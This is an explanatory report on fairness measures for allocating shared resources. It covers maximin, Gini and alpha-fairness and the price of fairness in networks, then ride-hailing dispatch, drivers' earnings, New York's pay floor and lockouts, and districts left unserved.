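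- The generalized Gini function, the Gini formula from the job game, is w₁z₍₁₎ + w₂z₍₂₎ + … + wₙz₍ₙ₎, with weights that never increase from one rank to the next.
- The average of the K worst-off agents is (z₍₁₎ + … + z₍K₎)/K. It equals the minimum when K is 1 and the ordinary average when K is n.

The mean of the K lowest payoffs is a special case of the Gini-weighted sum, with a weight of 1/K on each of those payoffs and zero on the rest. The table shows both measures for three allocations from the chain, using Gini weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

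| Rates (long, then short) | Average | Minimum | Product | Gini | Average of worst 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 12, 12, 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 3, 9, 9, 9 | 7.5 | 3 | 2,187 | 10.9 | 7 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 1,296 | 11.3 | 6 |

The middle row scores highest on the product, the most equal row on the Gini function, and the row that shuts one device out on the average of the worst three. Flatter Gini weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 reverse the Gini ranking, giving the three rows scores of 72, 66 and 60.

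In this network, a rank-based formula normally picks one of the two extremes. An extra Mbps for the lowest device adds w₁ to the score, however far behind that device is, and subtracts w₂ + w₃ + w₄. If the gain is larger than the loss, the dispatcher keeps raising the lowest rate until all the rates are equal, and if it is smaller, the dispatcher never starts. When K is 2, the gain and loss are equal and all three rows score 6. Under alpha-fairness, the lowest device's advantage in weight shrinks as the gap closes, so the dispatcher can stop partway.

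Kumar and Yeoh list properties that a fairness formula may satisfy, including the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raises the fairness score. The formulas above disagree because the other devices lose so much more than the long-route device gains. If it could gain 1 Mbps by taking only 1 Mbps from another device, none of the formulas would rank leaving it with nothing above equal rates, although the average would score the two equally.

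Tampubolon and Boche prove that each measure in a broad class equals the lowest weighted average of the agents' payoffs that an opponent could produce by choosing the weights, which must add up to 1. The measures differ in which weights the opponent may choose. If the weights must be equal, the result is the ordinary average. If any weights are allowed, the opponent puts all the weight on the worst-off agent, and the result is the minimum payoff. If no weight may exceed 1/K, the result is the average payoff of the K worst-off agents.

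Tampubolon and Boche tested this last measure in a simulation of ten wireless links that interfere with each other, where the dispatcher sets each link's transmission power. Maximising the average over all ten links gave the highest average signal quality and the lowest minimum. As K fell, the average tended to fall and the minimum to rise. However, setting K to 1 did not give the highest minimum. They suggest this may be because their algorithm converges slowly in that case. Jiang and Lu had a similar problem when they trained agents directly on the minimum in the job game.

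### Regularized maximin

Plain maximin ignores gains that don't raise the minimum, as with the doubled van fleet, so it can also leave capacity unused. If an engineer upgrades one link in the chain from 12 to 20 Mbps, the other two links still hold the minimum at 6 Mbps, but the short-route device on the upgraded link could now get 14 Mbps.

Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, fix this by maximising the minimum payoff plus ε times the average payoff, where ε is a very small positive number. With the upgraded link, the score rises from 6 + 6ε to 6 + 8ε if the device gets its extra 8 Mbps. Zhang and Shah prove that the resulting policy is Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

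A larger ε gives up some of the minimum for a higher total. In the original chain, the long-route device's rate is 6 when ε is below 2 and 0 when ε is above 2, so a designer can't get a compromise such as rates of 3, 9, 9 and 9 by adjusting ε.

Zhang and Shah tested their rule on a simulated factory in which products pass through several work cells and the slowest cell largely determines the pace. Each cell is an agent whose payoff is the number of partly finished products it processes, with later output counting for less. The table shows the results for four cells sharing 20 units of a resource.

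| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cell gives resources away | 180.41 | 198.45 | 216.49 | 234.53 | 829.88 |
| Highest total | 117.44 | 184.20 | 290.69 | 444.08 | 1,036.41 |
| Regularized maximin | 250.59 | 250.59 | 250.59 | 250.59 | 1,002.36 |

Regularized maximin more than doubles the lowest payoff compared with the highest-total policy, while reducing the total by 3.3%. Every cell also does better than it would if none of them shared. The payoffs are exactly equal under regularized maximin because it makes some choices at random, which balances the cells' expected output.

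Zhang and Shah calculate the policy for larger factories with a game much like Tampubolon and Boche's, in which one player picks a policy and the other picks the cell to judge it by. The algorithm starts with a few policies and cells, and adds another only when a player could do better with it. For the factory in the table, an approximate version took 35 seconds instead of 22 minutes and reached a minimum of 239.87, about 4% below the best possible.

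### How much of the total a rule can cost

In the factory, the price of fairness was 3.3%. In the chain, maximin cuts the total from 36 to 24 Mbps, a price of 33%. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis established the largest possible price for maximin and proportional fairness in a 2011 paper, *The Price of Fairness*. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extend the result to every α above 0. With n agents, the price is at most 1 minus the lowest value of

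(x^(1 + 1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1 + 1/α) + (n − x)x),

where x can be anything from 1 to n. Chain networks show where this fraction comes from. If x of the n devices each use one of x links and the rest use all of them, the fraction is exactly the share of the best total that remains under alpha-fairness. The bound is therefore the loss in the worst chain, except that x need not be a whole number.

For maximin, α is very large and the fraction is lowest at x = (n + 1)/2, which gives a bound of 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². For proportional fairness, the fraction is lowest at x = √n, and the bound is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

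| Agents | Maximin | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |

Real allocations can come very close to these limits. In a network with ten devices and five links, five devices have short routes and five have long ones, and six devices share each link. Maximin gives each device a sixth of a link's capacity. The total, measured in link capacities, is 10/6 instead of 5, a loss of 66.7%.

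The bounds rest on three assumptions. First, payoffs can't be negative. Second, the dispatcher can achieve any payoffs between those of two allocations, for instance by choosing between them at random. Third, every agent would get the same maximum payoff if the dispatcher considered only that agent's payoff. The passenger groups that share the vans don't meet the third assumption because their maximum payoffs are $60, $12 and $20. Maximin reduced their total payoff by 45%, although the bound for three agents with equal maximums is 25%. A more general version of the formula includes the ratio between the highest and lowest maximum. With a ratio of 5, the bound is 77%.

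Bertsimas and colleagues also bound how far the minimum can fall when a dispatcher uses a lower α instead of maximin. They suggest that a dispatcher with four agents could choose α = 2, where the worst-case losses are about equal, at up to 30% of the total and 32% of the minimum. Above 2, they argue, the dispatcher might as well use maximin, because the total can't fall much further.

### Why typical losses are smaller

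Bertsimas and colleagues tested the rules on flight data from two days of bad weather in the United States, with four airlines and around 4,000 flights. Each airline is an agent, and its payoff is the delay it saves compared with the existing policy, which allocates slots in the order of the original schedule. Maximising total savings left one airline with no savings on the first day and two with none on the second. Maximin gave all four airlines equal savings and reduced the total by 8.5% on one day and 5.6% on the other, far below the 36% bound.

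For the same weather and scheduled flights, the losses were much larger when payoff depended on each passenger's delay instead of each flight's. Maximin then reduced the total payoff by 31% and 27%. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so an hour saved on one of their flights added more to the total. When maximum payoffs differ by this ratio, the bound on the loss is 53%.

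The price of maximin can almost disappear when no agent is consistently harder to serve than the others. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) studies agents who share indivisible items, such as radio channels. Each agent's payoff from each item is an independent random draw from the same distribution. If very high payoffs are rare enough, the price of maximin approaches zero as the numbers of agents and items grow in proportion.

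The simplest case has one item per agent. If the dispatcher only considers matches above some minimum payoff, every agent can probably get an item as long as about ln N of the N items meet that minimum for each agent. With 100 agents, that is 4.6 items, so even the worst-off agent gets an item from roughly the top 4.6% of the payoff distribution. The allocation with the highest total payoff can't do much better, because its payoffs also come from near the top.

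How close the worst-off agent's payoff comes to the typical highest payoff depends on how payoffs are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then by Glazner and Leshem's formula the worst-off of 100 agents gets about 96% of the typical highest payoff in 100 draws. If they are exponentially distributed, so that a few matches are far better than the rest, the figure is 67%, and it rises only to 81% with a million agents. Glazner and Leshem note that convergence can be remarkably slow.

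The result also depends on the payoffs being independent. In the chain network, the long-route device needs three times as much capacity for every Mbps, and adding more identical chains would not change this. An engineer who wants to know whether maximin will greatly reduce the average payoff should therefore check whether the same agents always need more resources for the same payoff.

### Devices that share a cloud

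Diminishing returns are another reason for small losses. *Fair Resource Allocation for Fleet Intelligence* (Baser, Kale and colleagues, 2025) studies drones, cars and other devices that run their own machine-learning models and can borrow computing power from a shared cloud. In tests on image and language tasks, accuracy rose quickly with the first increases in computing power and then levelled off. The paper models a device's accuracy as (local compute + cloud compute)^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. It ranges from near 0 for easy tasks, where accuracy levels off early, to near 1 for hard tasks, where accuracy keeps improving.

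The Fair-Synergy system maximises the fleet's total accuracy. At the best allocation, one more unit of cloud compute would add the same accuracy on every device that receives any. Devices with weaker hardware get more cloud compute if tasks are equally hard, and devices with harder tasks get more if hardware is equal.

This is the condition for the highest average payoff (α = 0), although Baser and colleagues call it proportional fairness. Proportional fairness would instead compare percentage gains in accuracy. In *FairSynergy*, a post about the work, Oguzhan B. (2025) summarises the rule as giving each extra unit to the agent that benefits most. The rule still spreads resources widely because extra compute does little for a device that already has plenty.

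The choice of rule can make little difference, as a small example worked out from their formula shows. Two devices have no computing power of their own and share one unit of cloud compute, which is enough to give one device full accuracy. One device has an easy task (γ = 0.3) and the other has a hard one (γ = 0.6).

| Rule | Compute (easy, hard) | Accuracy (easy, hard) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
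| Highest average | 0.30, 0.70 | 70%, 81% | 75.2% |
| Proportional fairness | 0.33, 0.67 | 72%, 78% | 75.2% |
| Maximin | 0.38, 0.62 | 75%, 75% | 74.9% |
| Equal compute | 0.50, 0.50 | 81%, 66% | 73.6% |

As the rule becomes stricter, from maximizing the average to maximin, the least accurate device gains 5 percentage points of accuracy, the most accurate one loses 6, and the average barely changes. Dividing compute equally gives the lowest average and the lowest minimum.

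Baser and colleagues found the same pattern at the extremes in simulations with randomly chosen hardware, tasks and cloud capacity. Leximin, the strictest rule they tested, raised the worst performance most, while looser rules such as Fair-Synergy raised the best performance most. But the rules differed much more in average accuracy than they did in the example. With 100 devices, Fair-Synergy's average was 13% higher than that of leximin or an equal split when devices used trained models, and 51% higher when they were still training them. Across the main experiments, its advantage over the competing methods was 6% to 25% for trained models and 10% to 11% for training.

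Training also requires labelled data, a second shared resource, and this can put weaker devices at a disadvantage. Each resource has diminishing returns, which favours weaker devices. But in the model, accuracy is the product of a term for compute and a term for data, so extra data raises accuracy more on a device with more compute. To maximise total accuracy, the cloud therefore labels more data for devices that are already powerful.

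### Demand and waiting time

All of these formulas take only the payoffs as input, so two allocations with the same payoffs get the same score regardless of what the agents needed. Suppose the long-route device in the chain needs only 3 Mbps and the others need 12 Mbps each. A dispatcher that applies maximin to data rates without this information still reserves 6 Mbps for each device. The long-route device uses half of its share, and the others get only half of what they need.

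A designer can account for demand by defining payoff as the fraction of its demand that an agent receives. Maximin then gives the long-route device 2.4 Mbps and the others 9.6 Mbps each, which meets 80% of every device's demand and reduces the largest unmet share from 50% to 20%. The proportionally fair allocation doesn't change as long as no agent gets more than its demand, because dividing an agent's rate by its demand only subtracts a constant from the logarithm. That allocation is still 3, 9, 9 and 9 Mbps, which meets all of the long-route device's demand and 75% of the others'.

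The formulas also don't account for waiting if payoff is an average over time. Passenger groups X and Y, for example, had the same average payoffs whether they alternated or took five rounds each. Bertsimas and colleagues show how to include waiting with a call centre example. A group of customers gets a fixed value v from the service and loses c for every minute it expects to wait, so its payoff is v − cw for an expected wait of w minutes.

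This takes waiting into account, but it does not limit how long anyone waits. Suppose one group values the service at $20 and loses $1 for each minute it waits, while another values it at $8 and loses 50 cents a minute. The second group's payoff can never exceed $8. If staff are scarce, a maximin manager may answer the second group immediately and let the first wait 12 minutes, at which point both payoffs are $8. The expected wait can also be short even when a few waits are very long. The airline study has a similar limitation because it adds up delays within each airline, so one flight that waits five hours on the ground counts the same as ten that wait half an hour each. A designer who wants to prevent the five-hour delay has to treat each flight as a separate agent or set a maximum wait.

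## Drivers' earnings in ride-hailing

Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft divide paid trips among drivers. The drivers are the agents, and a driver's payoff is the value of the trips served minus the cost of reaching the passengers. One assignment has little effect on a driver's weekly earnings, but a dispatcher makes thousands of assignments a day, and the same drivers may lose out each time.

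### How a dispatcher matches requests to drivers

Dispatchers usually work in short rounds. Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, use rounds of 30 seconds. *LLM-ODDR* (2025), which tests a dispatcher built on a language model, uses rounds of one minute. To maximise total revenue, the dispatcher repeats these steps:

1. Collect the new requests and list the free drivers.
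2. Pair each request with every driver who could reach the passenger in time. In LLM-ODDR, the limit is 950 metres.
3. Value each pair as the worth of the trip minus the cost of the pickup.
4. Choose the set of pairs with the highest total value, with at most one request per driver and one driver per request.
5. Send out the drivers, who become free again wherever their passengers get out.

For example, one passenger might want a $30 trip to the airport and another a $12 trip across town, with three drivers close enough to serve either.

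| Driver | Earned so far today | Airport trip, after pickup cost | Cross-town trip, after pickup cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, in the centre | $100 | $29 | $10 |
| Q, in the centre | $60 | $27 | $10 |
| R, in a suburb | $20 | $24 | $6 |

The highest total, $39, comes from sending P to the airport and Q across town. R, who has earned the least, gets nothing. Earlier earnings can't affect this choice, because counting them adds the same $180 to every assignment. Luck also matters, since P gets a trip worth $19 more than Q's because P happens to be closer to the passenger, which makes the pickup cost $2 less.

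In *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing*, Makhdomi and Gillani (2024) say that location explains much of the earnings gap between drivers who work similar hours. Drivers in busy areas receive many requests, while suburban drivers often get none. They argue that giving low earners priority is not enough, since a driver in a quiet area would only get first choice of poor routes. Their system therefore also moves low earners to areas with higher predicted demand.

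### Raising the lowest earnings

Lesmana and colleagues apply maximin to each driver's earlier earnings plus earnings from the new trip. In the example, R gets the airport trip and reaches a total of $44, and either P or Q gets the trip across town. Together, the drivers earn $34 from the new trips instead of $39.

To find the maximin assignment, the dispatcher sets a minimum and rules out every option that would leave a driver below it. It then checks whether each driver still has an option, which can be going without a trip if the driver has already earned enough. At a minimum of $44, R must take the airport trip and the others can take any option. At $45, R has no option left, so $44 is the highest possible minimum.

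A platform may not want to make the minimum as high as possible. The paper's algorithm, REASSIGN, lets it choose a lower minimum. The algorithm starts from the assignment with the highest total. Whenever a driver falls short of the chosen minimum, it gives that driver their request from the maximin assignment. If another driver already has that request, the second driver switches to their own maximin request, and so on.

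Lesmana and colleagues prove that if the platform requires a fraction λ of the best possible minimum, the total is at least 2/(2 + λ) of the highest total, less a deduction for differences in pickup costs. Full maximin (λ = 1) therefore lowers the total by at most a third, plus that deduction. Unlike the bounds for chain networks, this fraction does not worsen as the number of agents grows. A trip is worth nearly the same to any driver, so reassigning it changes the total little. The large losses come from trips that nobody serves after the reassignment.

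Maximin can reduce drivers' total earnings by about a third while barely raising the lowest earnings. Suppose one driver has earned nothing today and another has earned $10. Both can reach a $10 trip, but only the first driver can reach the other available trip, which pays $9.90. If both trips are served, the first driver ends up with $9.90 and the second with $20. Maximin gives the first driver the $10 trip and leaves the second driver without one, so both end up with $10. The minimum rises by 10 cents, but the total falls from $29.90 to $20 and one passenger gets no ride.

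Maximin reduces the total payoff much less in real cases. To search for large losses, Lesmana and colleagues built single rounds from New York taxi data, with 105 to 142 requests, 20% more drivers than requests, and one group of drivers who had earned far less than the rest. In the case with the largest loss, maximin raised the lowest payoff from 51 to 328 seconds of travel time and reduced the total by less than 6%. In many other cases, the total fell by less than 1%.

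These percentages understate the cost because the total includes earlier earnings, which new assignments cannot reduce. In the three-driver example, maximin costs 13% of the new earnings but only 2% of the day's earnings so far. A second test avoided this problem by starting 2,000 vehicles with zero earnings. Over two simulated hours, even full maximin had a negligible effect on the total and raised the minimum considerably. However, the researchers had removed requests that ended far from other pickups, up to 4% of the data, because a vehicle might get stuck there, so the test left out some of the bad luck that makes drivers' earnings unequal.

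### Equal match rates

Drivers can also lose trips because of passengers' prejudice. Once a driver accepts a request, the passenger can see the driver's name and photo and has two minutes to cancel for free. Xu and Xu (2020), in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, cite a 2017 report in which Black Uber and Lyft drivers earned $13.96 an hour, compared with $16.08 for all other drivers. Women reported $14.26 and men $16.61. Xu and Xu attribute part of these gaps to discriminatory cancellations. A dispatcher that maximises profit adds to the problem, because it favours the drivers passengers prefer in order to avoid cancellations.

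One dispatch method for ride-hailing has separate settings for profit and fairness. Before any requests arrive, a program uses past data to draw up two plans, one with the highest expected profit and one with the highest match rate for the worst-off group of drivers. A group's match rate is the number of trips it gets divided by the number of drivers in it. For each request, the dispatcher follows the profit plan with probability p and the fairness plan with probability q. If p and q add up to less than 1, it rejects the request with the remaining probability.

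The better of Xu and Xu's two algorithms guarantees 0.46p of the best possible profit and 0.46q of the best possible fairness, where p and q add up to at most 1. The two guarantees therefore add up to at most 0.46. If p and q are both one half, the algorithm guarantees 23% of each. Xu and Xu also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fractions of these same benchmarks that add up to more than 1.

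The proof uses a case in which maximising profit conflicts sharply with equalising drivers' match rates. There are two drivers, and each passenger will consider only one. Passengers always accept the first driver but accept the second only 10% of the time. To maximise profit, the dispatcher always offers the first driver, so 100 requests produce 100 trips. To equalise the match rates, it must offer the second driver to about 91 of the 100 passengers. Each driver then gets about 9 trips, and about 82 passengers get no ride.

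Xu and Xu tested the simpler algorithm, whose guarantees add up to 0.32, on New York taxi records from 2013. The records did not include race, so the researchers generated both race and the acceptance rates. The algorithm did better than its guarantees, but a plain rule that always offered a driver from the group with the lowest match rate did better still on fairness. Despite the paper's title, this measure of fairness counts trips, not income. If P gets the airport trip and R the cross-town trip, their match rates are equal, although P earns $29 and R earns $6.

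### Levelling down

Kang, Chan and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow the gaps in income directly. In *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform*, they scored an assignment by the drivers' total payoff minus a weight times the variance of their payoffs. A trip's payoff is its distance minus the distance to the pickup, so it is negative when the drive to the pickup is longer than the trip. The researchers compared several methods on a week of Manhattan taxi requests from 2016. The reported totals and means imply 20 drivers.

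| Method | Total payoff | Lowest payoff | Highest payoff | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −1,514,736 | −75,804 | −75,654 | 1,697 |
| REASSIGN, adapted to reduce variance | 76,536 | 2,219 | 4,760 | 493,638 |
| Kang and colleagues' method | 95,824 | 4,566 | 5,932 | 85,194 |
| The same method without the fairness term | 2,194,901 | not reported | not reported | 2.68 billion |

Greedy, which picks the best-scoring assignment at each step, had by far the lowest variance. It did so by giving every driver trips that cost more than they brought in. Kang and colleagues explain that Greedy lowered the other drivers' earnings to the level of the lowest earner's instead of raising the lowest earner's.

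For example, suppose one driver is down $20 after a long pickup and can't reach any worthwhile trip, while another has broken even. The variance of their payoffs is 100. If the dispatcher sends the second driver on a trip that loses $5, the variance falls to about 56. The total payoff falls by $5, but the score, total minus variance, rises by almost 39 even though neither driver is better off.

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Any measure based only on gaps between payoffs counts this as an improvement. Maximin does not, because in the example the minimum is −$20 both before and after the losing trip. Leximin ranks the trip as a change for the worse because the second-lowest payoff falls. A maximin dispatcher may take a great deal from some drivers to give a little to another, but if it solves the problem correctly,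 it always chooses an assignment that makes the lowest payoff as high as possible.

Greedy has the lowest minimum payoff of the three methods for which a minimum is reported. Even by its own formula, it did worse than leaving all 20 drivers idle, which would have given a minimum, total and variance of 0. This is partly because Greedy chooses one step at a time. As in the job game, the first payoff raises the variance, so a dispatcher that looks only one step ahead may leave drivers idle even when giving each of them a good trip would score higher. The table does not test maximin itself, because Kang and colleagues changed REASSIGN's goal from raising the minimum to reducing the variance.

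The proposed method had the highest minimum payoff of the methods compared, but its fairness term greatly reduced the drivers' total payoff. Without the term, the total was 23 times as high and the average driver received about 109,700. Given that average and variance, at least 17 of the 20 drivers must have received more than 5,932, the highest payoff any driver received with the term. The worst-off driver may still have gained from the term, since the minimum without it is unknown.

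Much of this is due to the units. If every payoff doubles, the total doubles but the variance quadruples, so over a long period the variance far outweighs the total. Kang and colleagues recognise the problem and scale the variance down, but only by a factor of 0.6.

Drivers care more about weekly than daily earnings, so a dispatcher can let a driver fall behind early in the week if good trips are likely later. When the researchers removed the part of the system that forecasts requests, the variance at the end of the week rose from about 85,000 to 154,000.

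### Income-aware rules that raised the total

Taking drivers' incomes into account does not always reduce revenue. In *Uber Stable*, Acharya, Chen and Xiao (2024) simulated 15 drivers and 15 passengers over 50 rounds, matching them with the deferred acceptance algorithm. Drivers propose to the passengers they prefer, and each passenger holds on to the best offer so far. The resulting matching is stable, meaning that no driver and passenger would both prefer each other to their current matches. Passengers rank drivers by waiting time in the basic version, and the income-aware version also moves drivers who have earned less up the ranking.

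The income-aware version raised total revenue and revenue per ride, but it also slightly increased the spread of drivers' incomes, which it was meant to reduce. This is evidence that an income-aware rule need not reduce revenue, but not that incomes can be made more equal without losing revenue. Acharya and colleagues, who did the work for an undergraduate class, say the cause of the extra revenue needs further study. They do not report the lowest income.

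LLM-ODDR is a larger successor from 2025. One language-model step scores each request by its fare, how long the passenger has waited and how busy the destination is. A second step reviews the scores, and a third chooses a driver. The third step is instructed to consider fairness and is given each driver's past income and idle time. In a simulation with 100 drivers and Manhattan taxi data from 2015, total earnings were 70,598 with the fine-tuned model, compared with 50,985 with standard matching.

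Most of that gain may not come from fairness, because the system also looks ahead and moves idle drivers. Replacing only the driver-choosing step with standard matching reduced total revenue to 68,041. With the original step, which weighs drivers' incomes among other factors, revenue was about 4% higher. The paper reports median driver incomes but no minimum, so we don't know whether the worst-off driver gained or lost. The large language models took 17 to 30 seconds per decision, which is slow for live dispatch.

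A platform can also set drivers' pay separately from the trips they make. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing*, first find the assignments with the highest revenue and then divide the income among the drivers. The payments must add up to what passengers paid, cover each driver's costs, and give equal profits to drivers who start at the same place and time. In the three-driver example, P and Q would keep the trips worth $39 in total and could receive $19.50 each if the platform treats them as starting from the same zone. The total stays at its maximum, but this rule does not entitle R, who started in a suburb, to a share.

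A guaranteed minimum income covers every driver regardless of location. In *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021) calculated a theoretical lower limit on drivers' incomes. In their simulation with 200 drivers, the lowest-paid driver earned nearly twice that limit.

### New York's pay floor and the lockouts

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission set a legal minimum for Uber and Lyft drivers' pay in 2018, after a study found that 85% of drivers made less than the minimum wage (Fordham, 2024, *Bronx rideshare drivers continue to deal with lockouts*). A formula calculates the minimum for each trip from its time and distance, and adjusts it for the utilisation rate, the share of drivers' working time that they spend with a passenger.

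The adjustment is meant to cover time between trips. If the city wants drivers to earn $20 per working hour and they have a passenger 53% of the time (their utilisation rate), they need $37.74 for each hour with a passenger. If the rate is only 50%, they need $40. West Hawaii Today (2024) reports that the 2024 formula assumed a rate of 53%. If the actual rate fell short, the city would lower the assumed rate for the following year, and the companies would have to pay more per trip.

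A company can raise utilisation by finding more passengers or by letting fewer drivers log in. Suppose 106 drivers each want to work 10 hours and passengers need 530 hours of driving. For the table, suppose also that logged-in drivers share the trips evenly and that the company pays exactly the minimum.

| | Utilisation | Total pay | Pay per logged-in hour | Average daily pay, all 106 drivers | Lowest daily pay |
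|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works, rate assumed to be 53% | 50% | $20,000 | $18.87 | $188.68 | $188.68 |
| Everyone works, city lowers the rate to 50% | 50% | $21,200 | $20 | $200 | $200 |
| Company shuts out 6 drivers | 53% | $20,000 | $20 | $188.68 | $0 |

The company can raise hourly pay to the target at no cost by shutting out six drivers. The other 100 drivers then earn $200 each, the same as if the city had raised the pay per trip. The six earn nothing, but the hourly figure excludes them because they have no logged-in hours.

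Bloomberg's *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024) reported that Uber began locking drivers out of its app during periods of low demand in May 2024. Some drivers said their wages had fallen by as much as 50%. Uber and Lyft blamed a rule that requires them to pay drivers for idle time. That summer, New York City announced a deal for Uber to phase out its lockouts by early September. The phase-out depended on Lyft keeping its own utilisation rate high enough, according to City Limits. Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024) reported that lockouts continued into September. In October, a man who had driven for Lyft for seven years told Fordham that the app had shut him out for days and sometimes weeks at a time.

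The NYC Comptroller (2024) said the lockouts exploited a loophole in the pay law. An Uber spokesperson told West Hawaii Today that New York drivers had taken home more money and done more trips on average. Both statements could be true, because an average can rise while some drivers lose most of their work.

*Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025) simulated the same response in Amsterdam. Two platforms competed for 2,000 travellers and 200 drivers, who could earn €12 an hour in another job. With a pay floor, a platform had to top up the pay of any driver who earned less than the floor. With lockouts, a platform admitted only one driver for every ten travellers and favoured the drivers who had worked most often.

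| | No pay floor | €12 floor | €12 floor with lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active drivers | 85 | 166 | 65 |
| Average hourly income | €12.50 | €12.20 | €14.20 |
| Drivers who needed a top-up | none paid | 82% | 26% |
| Platform's average daily profit | €222 | −€620 | −€29 |

On its own, the floor protected the lowest earners, some of whom had made only about €3 an hour without it. It also attracted so many drivers that the platforms lost money. Lockouts removed most of that loss and raised hourly income by €2 for the drivers who remained, partly because the platforms could charge higher fares without attracting more drivers. The number of travellers using the platforms fell by about half.

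Whether this is good for drivers depends on what happens to the 101 who lose their place. If all of them find the €12-an-hour job the model assumes, the average across the original 166 drivers rises from €12.20 to about €12.90 an hour, and nobody earns less than €12. If they find no other work, the average falls to about €5.60 and the minimum to zero. In New York, many drivers had no second job. At a hearing in February 2025, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) heard that 70% of drivers for the large apps worked full-time.

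The commission voted in June 2025 to restrict lockouts and raise minimum pay by 5%, to $29.07 for a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles, amNewYork (2025) reported. The changes took effect on 1 August. According to the blog *Once upon a time…*, which summarised a New York Times report, the main restrictions required companies to give 72 hours' notice of a lockout and to wait at least 16 hours after a driver began accepting trips before locking that driver out. Notice gives drivers time to look for other work but doesn't replace the lost trips, so the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's rule text (2025) also changed how the city calculates and applies utilisation rates, to make it harder for companies to raise them by limiting who can log in.

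## Passengers and districts left unserved

A dispatcher can treat every driver alike and still leave some passengers without a ride. When the agents are passengers, or the districts they travel from, researchers often define payoff as the service rate, the fraction of an agent's requests that the fleet serves. Minimum payoff and the largest unmet share then always rank allocations the same way. Average payoff can rank them differently, and it also depends on whether the analyst averages over passengers or districts.

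### Why a fleet declines trips

A fleet that maximises revenue compares each fare with what the vehicle could earn elsewhere in the same time, including the drive to the pickup and any empty drive afterwards. Suppose vehicles in the centre earn $1 a minute. A $6 trip that lasts 5 minutes isn't worth accepting if reaching the passenger takes another 7, because the vehicle could earn $12 in those 12 minutes. A $25 trip to a remote suburb isn't worth accepting either if the drive takes 20 minutes each way and nobody there wants a ride back.

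Dispatch programs trained in simulation learn such rules without being given them. Dai, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation*, trained a program to run 300 electric robotaxis in a simulated Manhattan. It reached 91% of a theoretical upper limit on reward, and 89% when it could not send empty vehicles between regions. Dai and colleagues attribute this to selective service, in which the program accepts or declines a trip partly based on how it would position the fleet.

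Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao (2026), in *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, found that refusing passengers based on their destination can largely replace empty driving. In their model of a Manhattan robotaxi fleet, empty repositioning fell from 25.8% of vehicle time to 4.3% when the operator could consider destinations. Under the most profitable rule, a vehicle low on charge also turns down trips to places where extra charge is especially valuable, such as places far from the depot. Afèche and colleagues add that concern for service quality may limit how freely a real operator can refuse trips.

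### A high service rate with one district left out

Suppose a fleet receives 900 requests from the centre and 100 from the outskirts. A central trip takes 10 minutes of vehicle time and pays $10. An outlying trip takes 30 minutes, including empty driving, and pays $18. Serving everyone would take 12,000 vehicle minutes, but the fleet has only 9,600.

| Policy | Centre served | Outskirts served | Overall service rate | Worst unmet share | Fares |
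|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest revenue | 900 (100%) | 20 (20%) | 92% | 80% | $9,360 |
| At least half in each district | 810 (90%) | 50 (50%) | 86% | 50% | $9,000 |
| Equal service rates | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 80% | 20% | $8,640 |

Each outlying trip brings in $18 but takes as long as three central trips worth $30, so the fleet serves all the central requests first. It serves 92% of requests overall, but four out of five requests from the outskirts go unserved. No policy could reach a higher overall rate, because the most profitable trips here are also the quickest.

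Moving from the highest-revenue policy to equal service rates raises the total unmet share from 8% to 20% but cuts the worst unmet share from 80% to 20%, so the two measures rank the policies in opposite order. They could not disagree in this way when the three groups shared vans, because every trip used the same amount of capacity.

The average depends just as much on whether passengers or districts count as the agents. The three policies have average service rates of 92%, 86% and 80% over passengers, but 60%, 70% and 80% over the two districts, which reverses their ranking. An operator averaging over passengers and a city council averaging over districts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which policy is best.

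The fewer requests come from a district, the less the overall rate depends on it. If a district with 1% of all requests lost all service, the overall rate would fall by at most one percentage point.

Passengers who expect a refusal may also stop requesting rides. If 60 of the 80 refused passengers in the outskirts gave up, the fleet would receive only 40 requests from there and serve 20 of them. The recorded service rate would rise from 20% to 50% in the outskirts and from 92% to 98% overall, even though the number of rides had not changed. New York's public trip records are even more limited because they contain only completed trips. Afèche and colleagues had to use those trips as a proxy for demand, which makes demand appear low in any district that gets few rides.

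Remote districts can be better served than busy ones. In a simulation in *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026), passengers around the airport and in the southern industrial and residential areas could get a vehicle more easily than passengers in the busy commercial area, where more people competed for each one. Vehicles spent about two hours empty per request in those outlying areas, and more than one hour in every region. The simulated platform had plenty of vehicles, charged high fares from the airport and incurred penalty costs if it failed to maintain coverage, and the result might not hold without those conditions.

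### Averages over days and waiting times

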